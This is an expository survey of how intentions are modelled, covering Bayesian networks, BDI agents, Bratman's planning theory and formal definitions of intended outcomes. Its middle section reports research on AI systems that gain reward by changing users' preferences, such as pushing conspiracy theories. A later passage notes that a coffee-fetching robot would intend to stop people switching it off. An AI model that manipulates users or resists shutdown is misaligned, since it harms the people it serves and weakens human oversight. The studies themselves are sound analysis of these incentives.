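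In a fuller paper, *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) report tests of these methods. They first simulated an autonomous car meeting a human-driven one at a crossroads, with a penalty of 1 for delay and 100 for an accident. Over 800 runs, cars that reasoned at levels 1 and 2 had lower average penalties than a car at level 0. The "human" driver was a program that mostly chose the moves least likely to cause a crash if the other car moved at random. A level-1 planner models the other driver in a similar way, so the test favoured the method.

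They then compared their planner, renamed I-POMDP Lite, with an approximate interactive POMDP in a competitive game with ten states. The scores are averages over 1,000 contests:

| Planner | Moves it looks ahead | Opponent sees part of the state | Opponent sees everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 seconds |
| Interactive POMDP | 3 | no result | no result | out of memory after 10 hours |
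| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 seconds |

To look three moves ahead, the interactive planner would have had to handle 1,587,010 combinations of a state and an opponent's belief. Its heavy loss to the opponent who saw everything is less informative, because that opponent matched I-POMDP Lite's assumption exactly and violated the interactive planner's. The other opponent suited the interactive planner, which still scored lower. Against that opponent, I-POMDP Lite's advantage was within the margin of error when it looked one move ahead, so its clear win at ten moves probably came in large part from looking further ahead. Hoang and Low ran both programs themselves, and a better approximation might have narrowed the gap.

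### When help changes the intention

All these planners treat the other agent's intention, or strategy, as something to discover, but a planner can also influence it. In Lin and colleagues' maze, the helper already does so, because the human cannot choose a subtask that the helper has finished. In the kitchen, if the host remarks that the coffee is stale, Ruth might decide on tea. The host can represent this influence by replacing P(i′ | i) with P(i′ | i, h), which adds an arrow from his action, h, to her next intention, i′.

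Filtering works as before, but planning changes, because the host can now choose an action for its effect on what Ruth wants. Suppose he makes excellent tea and poor coffee, and she wants coffee. Each morning he earns a reward of 1 for serving tea if she wants tea, or 0.6 for serving coffee if she wants coffee. He can also spend one morning talking her out of coffee, which earns nothing that day but makes her want tea from then on. Over n mornings, serving coffee earns 0.6n, while changing her mind and then serving tea earns n − 1. If she stays for three mornings or more, a host who maximises this reward will change her mind.

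*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive in AI systems. In its model, the person has a changeable cognitive state, θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function for judging what the system does. The system's actions affect both the outside world and θ. θ is broader than intention because it covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including beliefs and emotions.

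In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure at −100 and, once he has changed, each later one at +100. After three steps the total is 100, and a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will always choose to influence him if it plans that far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a planner with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

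We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is wrong. The kitchen figures fit both a host who honestly warns Ruth about his coffee and one who mocks her taste until she gives in. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| The system tries to satisfy | Main difficulty |
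|---|---|
| the person's wishes at each moment | It can gain by changing them. |
| the wishes they end up with | It can ignore every earlier objection. |
| the wishes they started with | It may prevent them from changing their mind. |
| the wishes they would have had without the system | It gives up on helping them improve on those wishes, and may still influence them. |
| their wishes at each moment, without altering how those would have developed | Often it can do little or nothing. |
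| their wishes at the next step only | It plans poorly, and some influence pays off at once. |
| one version of their wishes, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it. |
| every version, by never doing worse than inaction in the eyes of any of them | Often only inaction qualifies. |

Satisfying someone's wishes can also change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

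Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow the first rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Their argument is about incentives, and their small, invented examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis assumes that the system is given every version of the person's wishes and how its actions would change them. A real system would have to learn both, but better inference would not remove the difficulty, which arises even when both are known.

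### Do acyclic graphs leave intentions without causes?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI safety research implicitly uses directed acyclic graphs in which human intention has no parents, as if people formed their goals outside the physical world. They acknowledge in a footnote that this description of the field is their personal opinion. Mitelut and colleagues call for graphs with cycles because upbringing, culture, politics and AI systems all influence what people intend, and people's actions influence some of these in turn.

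The objection does apply to some models. The four-variable kitchen network had no arrow pointing to I. This means only that nothing else in the network influences Ruth's intention, not that her intention came from nowhere. The omission is harmless when the other variables concern cupboards. But if the network also contains a helper who talks to her, leaving out an arrow to I implies that he cannot affect what she wants.

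But a DBN can represent feedback without a cycle by spreading it over time. What the host says on Monday affects what Ruth intends on Tuesday, which affects what she does and therefore what he says on Wednesday. Every arrow points forward, so the graph has no loops even though each person keeps influencing the other. If they influence each other within a single time step, the modeller can use shorter steps. Mitelut and colleagues' simulations, in which agents learn from repeated interactions, could also be drawn this way.

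Adding the arrows does not settle which of Ruth's intentions the host should serve. Carroll and colleagues consider making θ part of the state and using a single reward function that depends on it. If that function always uses the current θ, the result is the first rule in the table, which creates an incentive to change people. Otherwise, the modeller still has to choose which θ to use. A cyclic graph would leave the same choice open. Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should treat preserving human agency as a separate objective. This is an answer to the question of what the system should aim for, and a modeller could adopt it with either kind of graph.

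### Agents that learn

A helper can also change how someone pursues an intention. An ordinary DBN uses the same tables at every step, so it fits an agent whose beliefs change but whose way of acting on them stays the same. When an agent learns by trial and error, her policy table changes.

Ånestrand (2024), in the master's thesis *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, represents this by making the tables into variables, called mechanism variables. The introductory example is a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Each time step has four variables:

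- the policy, which gives the probability of picking each option
- the action, which depends on the policy
- the reward mechanism, which gives the distribution of rewards for each option and stays the same
- the reward, which depends on the action and the reward mechanism

The next policy depends on the present policy, action and reward. Ånestrand uses the term "update edges" for the arrows from the action and the reward to the next policy, because they run from an ordinary variable to one that stands for a table. A modeller may use an update edge only if the influence continues at every later step. If something affects the agent's choice only once, the arrow should go to the action instead.

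Suppose the cupboards have solid doors again, and the host puts the coffee on the left on 60% of mornings and on the right on the others. Ruth forms no belief about this, and at first she opens the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.5. Under an update rule from another of Ånestrand's examples, that probability rises by 0.05 whenever she opens the left and finds coffee, or opens the right and finds none. Otherwise it falls by 0.05, and it stops changing once it reaches 0 or 1. She will probably end up always opening the left-hand cupboard, but there is a 1.7% chance that she settles on the right-hand one.

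If the host then moved the coffee permanently to the right-hand cupboard and told Ruth, she would keep opening the left-hand one. A guest who acted on a belief about the coffee would switch at once. An observer who has seen Ruth's choices improve can use this difference to tell whether she acquired a new belief or a new policy.

No variable in the bandit network represents a goal. Ånestrand wants to show how a description in terms of goals can emerge once learning has settled. The simplified graph leaves out the individual steps and draws an arrow directly from the reward mechanism to the policy. If the host had favoured the right-hand cupboard from the start, Ruth would probably have learned to open that one, and this dependence is the reason for describing her as seeking coffee. The arrow represents what she would have learned under different conditions, so it does not imply that she would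 respond to a change now.

Update edges also let a helper influence someone without trying to persuade her. If the host brings coffee whenever Ruth stays in her chair, she will learn to stay there. But if he still uses the action table he drew up when she fetched her own coffee, he will take her staying seated as a sign that she does not want any.

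## Commitment and plans: what a hidden intention variable leaves out

In the networks so far, Ruth's intention is a variable that keeps its value with some probability and makes some actions more likely. Michael Bratman gives intentions a much larger role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he treats them as parts of larger plans, which guide what people go on to think about as well as what they do.

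Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go, so he can stop deliberating about that. He must then work out how to get to the airport. His plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out some options, such as the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab or a bus, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost. His plans have to be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he normally sticks to them unless something relevant changes.

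### Can beliefs and desires do the same work?

On a simpler view, Ruth intends to make coffee if she wants it more than any of her other options and believes she can make it. An observer who accepted this view could remove the intention variable and calculate her actions from her beliefs and rewards, as Baker and colleagues do with the student and the food trucks.

Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, replies that people often settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose Ruth likes coffee and tea equally and knows where both are. She decides on coffee and looks for a filter. Her desires and her beliefs about the kitchen haven't changed since before she decided, so they cannot explain why she isn't looking for a teapot. The network can represent this case because intention is a separate variable whose value at each step affects its value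 at the next.

However, the network assumes that Ruth has always made up her mind. If the host gives coffee and tea a probability of 0.5 each, this could mean that he doesn't know which she has chosen or that he thinks she hasn't chosen yet. He can separate the two cases by adding the value "undecided" to the intention variable. The difference matters if he wants to help, because watching an undecided guest will not reveal a choice, but offering her coffee might prompt her to make one.

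Boella (2002) defends a more sophisticated reduction in *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents*. Boella's agent starts with rough plans, each with a highest and lowest estimate of its value. As the agent fills in the details, the estimates become more precise, and it discards any plan whose best outcome is worse than another plan's worst. But thinking takes time, and the plans lose value in the meantime. When more thinking would lose more value than it gained, the agent stops, and its best unfinished plan becomes its intention. It then sticks to that plan because looking for a better one isn't worth the time.

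Boella explains why commitment can be sensible without treating it as a basic part of the mind. But the agent still has to remember its plan. Two agents with the same desires and the same beliefs about the world could stop thinking at different points and end up with different plans, so an observer who accepts this explanation still has a use for the intention variable.

### Why limited agents need plans

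An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action from scratch at every moment, but a real agent takes time to think, and the world may change before it finishes. Suppose Ruth has four half-days to fill and ten ways to fill each. If she plans them all together, she has 10,000 combinations to compare, but if she has already settled three of them, she only has to compare the ten options for the fourth.

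Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) builds on Bratman's theory. A BDI architecture is a design for an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, and the paper gives intentions the same status as the other two. It represents each world the agent considers possible as a tree that branches wherever she has a choice. It represents her goals by keeping only the branches she wants to pursue, and her intentions by keeping only those she has committed herself to.

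Rao and Georgeff add probabilities and payoffs in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*. Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who can keep his seat, run for the Senate or retire. He knows that he could retire but does not seriously consider it, so the model includes that option in his beliefs but not his goals. Keeping his House seat is worth 200, winning a Senate seat 300, and losing the Senate race 100. He compares the expected values of the remaining plans and commits to the best one.

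With these payoffs, Phil should run if his chance of winning is above one half. Suppose he decides to run when he estimates that chance at 55%, and a month later he lowers his estimate to 49%. Running is now worth 198, against 200 for staying in the House. An agent who recalculated constantly would switch. But Phil has hired staff and arranged his year around the campaign, and even working out how to undo all this could take more effort than the two-point gain would justify.

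### Persistence and commitment

Suppose Ruth has a 0.95 chance of keeping her intention at each step. Her chance of keeping it for ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These figures fit two very different ways of acting. Ruth may make a decision and carry on with it, though she sometimes thinks again, or she may decide afresh at every step and reach the same decision 19 times out of 20.

To tell a committed guest from one who decides afresh, the host needs what Bratman calls a "would-change" case, in which the guest learns something that would change her decision if she reconsidered it. The guest who decides afresh will change course, while the committed guest may not. In a "wouldn't-change" case, both carry on as before.

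The network can represent this difference if reconsideration depends on belief. Let ρ(b′) be the probability that Ruth reconsiders when she has belief b′, and let D(i′ | b′) be the probability that she would choose intention i′ if she decided afresh. Then

P(i′ | i, b′) = (1 − ρ(b′)) · 1[i′ = i] + ρ(b′) · D(i′ | b′)

where 1[i′ = i] equals one if the intention stays the same and zero otherwise. For a guest who always decides afresh, ρ is 1 and her previous intention disappears from the formula. Her intention may still last a long time, but only because the beliefs and desires behind it do.

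For example, suppose Ruth, a guest, sets out to make coffee and finds that her host has just made a pot of tea. With no plan, she would choose the tea 90% of the time. She therefore switches 90% of the time if she always decides afresh, and 18% of the time if she reconsiders with probability 0.2. But the host cannot infer commitment from the 18% alone, because a guest who reconsiders 90% of the time and then chooses tea 20% of the time would switch just as often. He needs to find out separately what Ruth chooses on mornings when she has no plan.

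Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. According to the survey entry *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent has a persistent goal if she wants something to become true, believes that it isn't true yet, and will keep the goal until she believes that she has achieved it or that it will never come true. She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of doing it while believing that she is about to do it, which excludes doing it by accident.

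In the network, a persistent goal survives each step with probability 1 until Ruth's belief meets one of these conditions. Her belief is a matter of degree, so the host has to decide how sure she must be. If he requires certainty, a guest who is 97% sure that the coffee has run out must go on looking.

Rao and Georgeff call an agent with this kind of persistence "fanatically committed". She might keep looking for coffee after she has stopped wanting it. An agent with a "relativized" commitment can also drop her goal if she comes to believe some other specified condition holds. If that condition is that she no longer wants coffee, the network needs a variable for desire as well as one for intention.

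### When to reconsider

Bratman distinguishes three kinds of news. If Ruth learns that there is no coffee, she must reconsider, because she cannot rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible. If she finds a second tin, she has no reason to reconsider. The pot of tea falls between the two, and whether she reconsiders depends on her habits, since deliberating about every such case would use up the time she is trying to save.

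Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in response to a conflicting option and bold when it does not. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that arrives to mend a computer screen with a replacement picture tube:

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | reconsiders and turns it up | yes, because this is much cheaper |
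| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | reconsiders and repairs it | no, because the gain is too small to justify the time |
| The old tube is repairable but will probably fail again soon | reconsiders and replaces it anyway | no |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | carries on | yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two is easy | carries on | no |
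| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | carries on | yes |

Rosie cannot know in advance which of these situations it is in. Its designers can make it more cautious so that it misses fewer good opportunities, but it will then waste more time on fruitless comparisons. Bratman therefore judges the habit by its expected long-run effects. If the habit is good enough, an agent can reasonably stick to a plan even when changing it would have been better.

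The function ρ can represent such a habit. But the host would need to see how Ruth responds to many kinds of news before he could tell whether she is stubborn, because a single refusal to change course fits both a good habit and a bad one.

### Finding means and ruling out options

If the host fills in the action table by full planning, Ruth has a complete plan for getting coffee as soon as she intends to get it. She can never be like a traveller who intends to fly on Sunday evening but, an hour before departure, has not thought about how to reach the airport, a failure Bratman calls means-end incoherence. An agent with a limited search budget is more realistic because it can have a goal before it has a complete plan.

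The softmax policy also has no filter, because it gives every possible action a nonzero probability. Suppose Bratman's cab is worth 0.8 and the limousine, which would make him miss his friend, is worth 0.3. With β = 3, he takes the limousine 18% of the time. If the company improves its offer and the limousine's value rises to 0.6, he takes it 35% of the time.

If he had filtered out the limousine, he would not be considering it, so a slightly better offer would make no difference. Bratman and colleagues add an override to the filter, so that a good enough offer makes the agent reconsider the plan that rules it out. An observer who gradually improved the offer would then see no response at first, then a sudden change. A modeller could reproduce this pattern by giving some actions zero probability under the current plan and letting the override raise ρ.

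### Conflicting intentions

Suppose Ruth promises her host that she will stay for dinner and her sister that she will catch the five o'clock train. She intends to do both and has not noticed the conflict. If the modeller merges conflicting intentions into one variable, as Han and Pereira do, the model cannot represent Ruth as having both. If the modeller gives each intention its own variable, the modeller has to decide how probable it is that she has both.

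Setting the probability of Ruth's mistake to zero makes it impossible, although people do double-book themselves, while setting it to 0.02 makes it rare. Neither setting represents double-booking as a mistake, since many rare things are not mistakes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays, he regards consistency as a demand of practical rationality. Someone who disregards it shows that she is bad at reasoning about what to do.

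The same problem arises with belief. The belief table can describe a guest who gives each report half its proper weight, but nothing in it marks her reasoning as poor. The modeller judges it poor by comparing it with Bayes' rule, and could likewise compare Ruth's intentions with a rule of consistency.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies the rule for intentions. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) responds to sceptics such as Niko Kolodny, who asks whether coherence is more than "psychic tidiness". Bratman accepts that the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why someone should be consistent in a particular case. He argues that the norms also reflect what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself, at one time and over time.

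The network has a similar difficulty with intentions that end. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons*, holds that an agent must act on an intention unless she deliberately repudiates it, but that she may repudiate it without a reason. On this view, Ruth does nothing wrong if she changes her mind about coffee, but she fails to do something rationality requires if her intention just fades. A 5% chance of losing the intention covers both cases. The modeller can separate them by adding a variable for whether she reconsidered and allowing a small chance that the intention lapses when she did not.

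### Partial plans and plans for later

Plans usually have gaps. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who plans to give a lecture, collect a book on the way back, attend a meeting and pick up her child from school. She has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run, which route to take to the bookshop or which credit card to use.

Whether two plans conflict can depend on how detailed they are. If she intends to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still intend to buy the book, because she could pay by card, but she can't intend to buy it with cash. A label such as "book" leaves out the payment method, so it can't be used to check for this conflict.

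A modeller could make each value of the intention variable I a timetable for the day. With eight slots, each holding one of five activities or a blank, there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible timetables. A complete table of transition probabilities between them would have about 2.8 trillion entries. The modeller would therefore need to give each slot its own variable and specify which slots affect each other, much as Krauthausen and Hanebeck divide a plan into parts.

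Intentions about the future are also harder to infer. If Ruth intends to visit her sister on Sunday, that may not affect what she does in the kitchen on Wednesday. The host might learn of her intention only when it filters her options, for example when she turns down his invitation to Sunday lunch. A network in which intentions affect only the steps towards a goal could not use this evidence.

### Is an intention a kind of belief?

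Some philosophers hold that to intend to do something is to believe, in a special way, that one will do it. Ruth's decision to make coffee would then be a belief that she will make coffee, and this belief would lead her to make it. This view would explain why people can usually say what they are about to do without observing themselves. It would also explain why intentions should be consistent, since beliefs should be.

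On this view, the network could omit a separate intention variable, because Ruth's beliefs would cover her future actions as well as the contents of the cupboards. However, the two kinds of belief would have to change in different ways. She updates her belief about the cupboards when she gets new evidence, but she can become confident that she will make coffee simply by deciding to.

The lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* describe a related objection from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that reasons for intending to do something seem different from reasons for believing that one will do it. Ruth's record of sleeping late is a reason to believe she will oversleep tomorrow, but not a reason to intend to oversleep. She may also intend to return a book while thinking she will probably forget.

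Treating goals as beliefs too creates a further problem. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the left-hand cupboard holds coffee, and she can get coffee only by opening it. If she is 50% likely to open it, she should expect coffee with probability 0.45. Now suppose that wanting coffee means holding that expectation at a higher level. At 0.9, her beliefs are consistent only if she is certain to open the cupboard, which is the right result. At 0.99, she must also become more confident that there is coffee inside, which is wishful thinking.

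The modeller could prevent this by letting the goal change only her beliefs about her own actions. But he would then be separating those beliefs from her beliefs about the world, which is the distinction the variables B and I were meant to represent. A merged variable also could not represent the double-booked guest, because a single probability distribution cannot assign probabilities near 1 both to Ruth catching the train and to her staying for dinner if she cannot do both.

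### Hybrids, schedules and standing commitments

*A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains* (Rens, 2010) combines a BDI architecture with a POMDP planner. BDI agents can choose between goals and commit to one, but they usually take their plans from a library. A POMDP planner can create a new plan under uncertainty, but does not cope well on its own with complicated goals and a changing environment. In the hybrid, the BDI part selects a goal and the planner generates a plan to achieve it. Reconsideration is an additional component, so a modeller can switch it off to see what it contributes. Rens did this in simulations that varied how quickly the world changed.

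In terms of the five-variable network, the hybrid separates choosing I from calculating the policy for that value of I. This saves computation because the agent does not have to plan for every goal at every step. But the hybrid is a design for an agent, so to use it for inference, the host would still have to work backwards from the agent's actions to its goal, belief and reasons for reconsidering.

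van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, focus on when an agent will act. They describe Bobby, a household robot whose first version abandons each task when it receives a new one. The next version delays everything until the last moment and reaches the shop after it has closed. A third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them, so it spends three hours cleaning and fails to buy the ingredients for dinner.

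In one logic of intention, each intention is an action paired with a time. An agent's "strong" beliefs do not depend on its intentions, while its "weak" beliefs assume that it will carry them out. If an agent intends to buy food this morning, it weakly believes that it will have something to cook this afternoon, and can plan accordingly. A modeller could represent this in the network by adding an arrow from the intention variable to the belief variable at the next time step, keeping the two variables separate.

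Intentions and beliefs are coherent if the agent weakly believes that it can carry out all its intended actions together. Suppose Bobby has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment, but not both. An intention to buy both is then incoherent. When Bobby accepts a new intention, it may have to drop an old one, but it does not change its strong beliefs to accommodate the new intention.

This handles consistency better than assigning incoherent intentions a probability of zero, because the logic can represent an incoherent set of intentions and show what is wrong with it. A modeller could test the values of I for consistency in the same way and still allow agents to fail the test.

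The test does not exclude every bad plan. If Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, and the only way to afford both is to rob a bank in between, the logic may imply that Bobby will rob the bank. In the logic, the effects of actions are also certain and beliefs have no probabilities, so an observer could not use it alone to infer intentions from ambiguous behaviour.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) considers how an AI assistant should act on commitments that last for months. Having a lasting intention does not determine when to act on it. For example, an assistant may notice a serious warning from a work system, several family messages about a school event, and a health alert that its user has not moved for hours. It has a standing commitment to help with all three, but should not interrupt the user about all of them at once.

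Ferreira proposes an "activation gate" between commitments and behaviour. At this gate, the assistant decides whether to act, ask, keep watching, wait or deliberately do nothing, based on the situation, its commitments, its uncertainty and what the user has authorised. A modeller could add the gate to the network as a variable between I and A, so that an intention could stay dormant without disappearing. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show that such a gate would improve assistants' decisions.

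The gate would also give an observer more explanations to consider. An assistant that stays silent may have no relevant commitment, may have missed the warning, or may have decided to wait. Ferreira wants assistants to leave a traceable record when they hold back, which could help an observer distinguish these cases.

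## Telling intended results from side effects

Most actions have results that the agent expects but does not pursue. Suppose the host is asleep and his only coffee is whole beans. Ruth switches on the grinder because she wants coffee, and she knows the noise will wake him. The next morning another guest, Nora, switches it on because she wants him awake. She knows it will also produce ground coffee, which she doesn't care about. The two guests have the same beliefs and do the same thing, but Nora intends to wake the host and Ruth only foresees that he will wake.

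If the host uses values such as "grind the beans" for the intention variable, he has only relabelled the action. Both guests then have the same intention, and the network treats them alike at every step. He could instead use results as values, with "coffee" for Ruth and "host awake" for Nora. The network can then represent the difference, but the sound of the grinder is equally likely under both values, so hearing it doesn't help him tell which one a guest intends. He also needs a rule for deciding which of an action's many results the agent intends.

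### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends an outcome of her action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for her. Their first example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

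Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice assigns a utility of 10 to growth, −2 to carrying the water, and −1 to the mud that watering leaves on the path.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of watering | Value of not watering |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 0 |
| the plants grow | 7 | 10 |
| the path is muddy | 7 | −1 |

Guaranteeing growth makes not watering the better choice, while guaranteeing mud makes it worse. Alice therefore intends the growth and not the mud.

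The rule can also exclude a side effect that she likes. If mud is worth 1 to her because her dog enjoys it, watering is worth 9. She would still stay indoors if growth were guaranteed, since that gives her 10, so the mud is not part of her reason for watering. If mud is worth 3, watering is worth 11, and she stays indoors only if both results are guaranteed, so she intends both. In this example, the mud becomes part of her aim once it is worth more to her than the effort of carrying the water.

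Ward and colleagues use a refinement for agents with several reasons to act. They look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and they count everything in such a set as intended. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. If one benefit were guaranteed even if she didn't donate, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but with two guaranteed it would be worth 8. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but this is a side effect because it belongs to no smallest set.

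Under the rule, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed anyway. Ward and colleagues contrast these cases with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which he knows will burn. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still set the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. The law has a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A court that used it could hold Bob responsible for intentionally destroying the car, so the test does not settle what he should be held responsible for.

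### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues state the test in a structural causal influence model. This is a graph without loops that contains a decision, one or more utilities and other variables. Functions determine every variable except the decision from its parents and from chance factors outside the graph, and a "setting" is one assignment of values to all those factors. An agent who follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome of variable O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, a collection of settings W in which to fix them, with e among the settings for O, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

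E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_{Y_π|W}]

The left-hand side is the total utility the agent expects from her own policy. The right-hand side is the total utility she would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y took the values that π would have given them in the settings in W. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the inequality.

The settings matter when an outcome sometimes happens by itself. For example, a program might recommend videos and gain utility when the user watches. It intends her to watch in settings where its choice of video keeps her watching, but not in settings where she has fallen asleep with the app running, because the video then plays whatever the program recommends.

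Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published a related definition in 2018. They first define an intention to influence a variable, using the same idea of a guaranteed effect. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if she intends to influence the variable, the value is possible under her policy, and no other possible value would be better for her. Ward and colleagues object to the last condition. If the program gains most when the user falls asleep, the older definition implies that it intends only that outcome, which it cannot affect, and not the ordinary watching that explains its choice. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if, in her own model of the world, her decision is an actual cause of it.

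The definition also implies that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from her decision to that outcome and on to her utility. In Ruth's graph, an arrow runs from the grinder to the host's waking, but none continues from there to her utility. The five-variable network has neither separate variables for an action's results nor a utility variable, so a modeller has to add both to apply this test.

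### Testing what an agent does

An observer who does not know the agent's utilities can guarantee the outcome and see whether she acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and keeps to her original policy only if it is strictly better than the alternative.

Real agents will not meet these conditions exactly, but the host can still use the idea with a softmax policy. Suppose he has heard the grinder and thinks it equally likely that his guest wanted coffee or wanted him awake. The next morning he comes down before her. Achieving her aim has a utility of 1, and the effort of grinding subtracts 0.1. With β = 3, a guest who wants coffee grinds the beans with probability 0.94. A guest who wanted him awake does so with probability 0.43, because he is already up and her choice changes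 her utility by only 0.1. If she leaves the grinder alone, the probability that she had wanted to wake him rises to 0.90. If she uses it, the probability that she wanted coffee rises only to 0.69.

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. Other researchers had earlier trained one program only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They did not check every combination of outcomes, which would have been impractical.

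They also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt to fix an outcome:

| Task | Added information | Change in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It stops urging the user to call for help and recommends aspirin |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting |
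| Make the user say "banana" | The user mentions an apple | It goes on hinting at a banana |
| Translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | The user already knows how to make C-4 | It refuses to translate |

The banana example is the most convincing because the apple serves as a control, showing that the model did not stop hinting merely because the user had named a fruit. The heart attack example has no such control.

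Taken at face value, the C-4 result would mean that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the French text was about until the added sentence named it, or it may have recognised the subject but given more weight to avoiding harm once the subject was mentioned explicitly. In the five-variable network, the added sentence was meant to fix an outcome, but it also changed what the model observed and could have changed its belief or its goal. These results are individual demonstrations rather than measured rates, and they don't show how newer models would behave.

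### The intention quotient

Other researchers look for evidence of intention without asking what the agent values. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want to help investigators decide whether a self-driving car that hit someone acted as if it meant to. They compare the car's chance of reaching the outcome with the highest and lowest chances that any policy could have given it in the same state:

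ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

P_π is the chance of a collision under the car's own policy. The result, called the intention quotient, is 1 if the car did everything it could to cause the collision and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid one. The denominator is the "scope of agency", σ(s), which measures how much the car could change the chance of a collision. Over a sequence of states, the quotient is an average weighted by σ, so states where the car had little influence count less.

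Suppose that the figures for three moments before a collision are as follows:

| Moment | Lowest chance | Car's chance | Highest chance | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Just before impact | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The weighted quotient is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.0 = 0.63, and the average scope of agency is 0.33. In the case study in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) requires an average scope of at least 0.5. If that requirement is met, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The invented car's scope is too low and its quotient lies between the two thresholds, so an investigator could not yet draw a conclusion.

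In that situation, the method generates similar scenarios and adds their results to the average. The case study simulates a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing, near a puddle that makes the road slippery and a parked truck that blocks the view. The program can vary these conditions to find out what the car would have done on a drier road or with a clearer view. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that their method can distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions when they compare different driving programs.

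The answer depends partly on which policies the investigator includes in the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonable ones, such as stopping when nobody is near. If excluding them raised the lowest chance in the second row from 0.10 to 0.50, that row's quotient would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, even though the car's behaviour had not changed.

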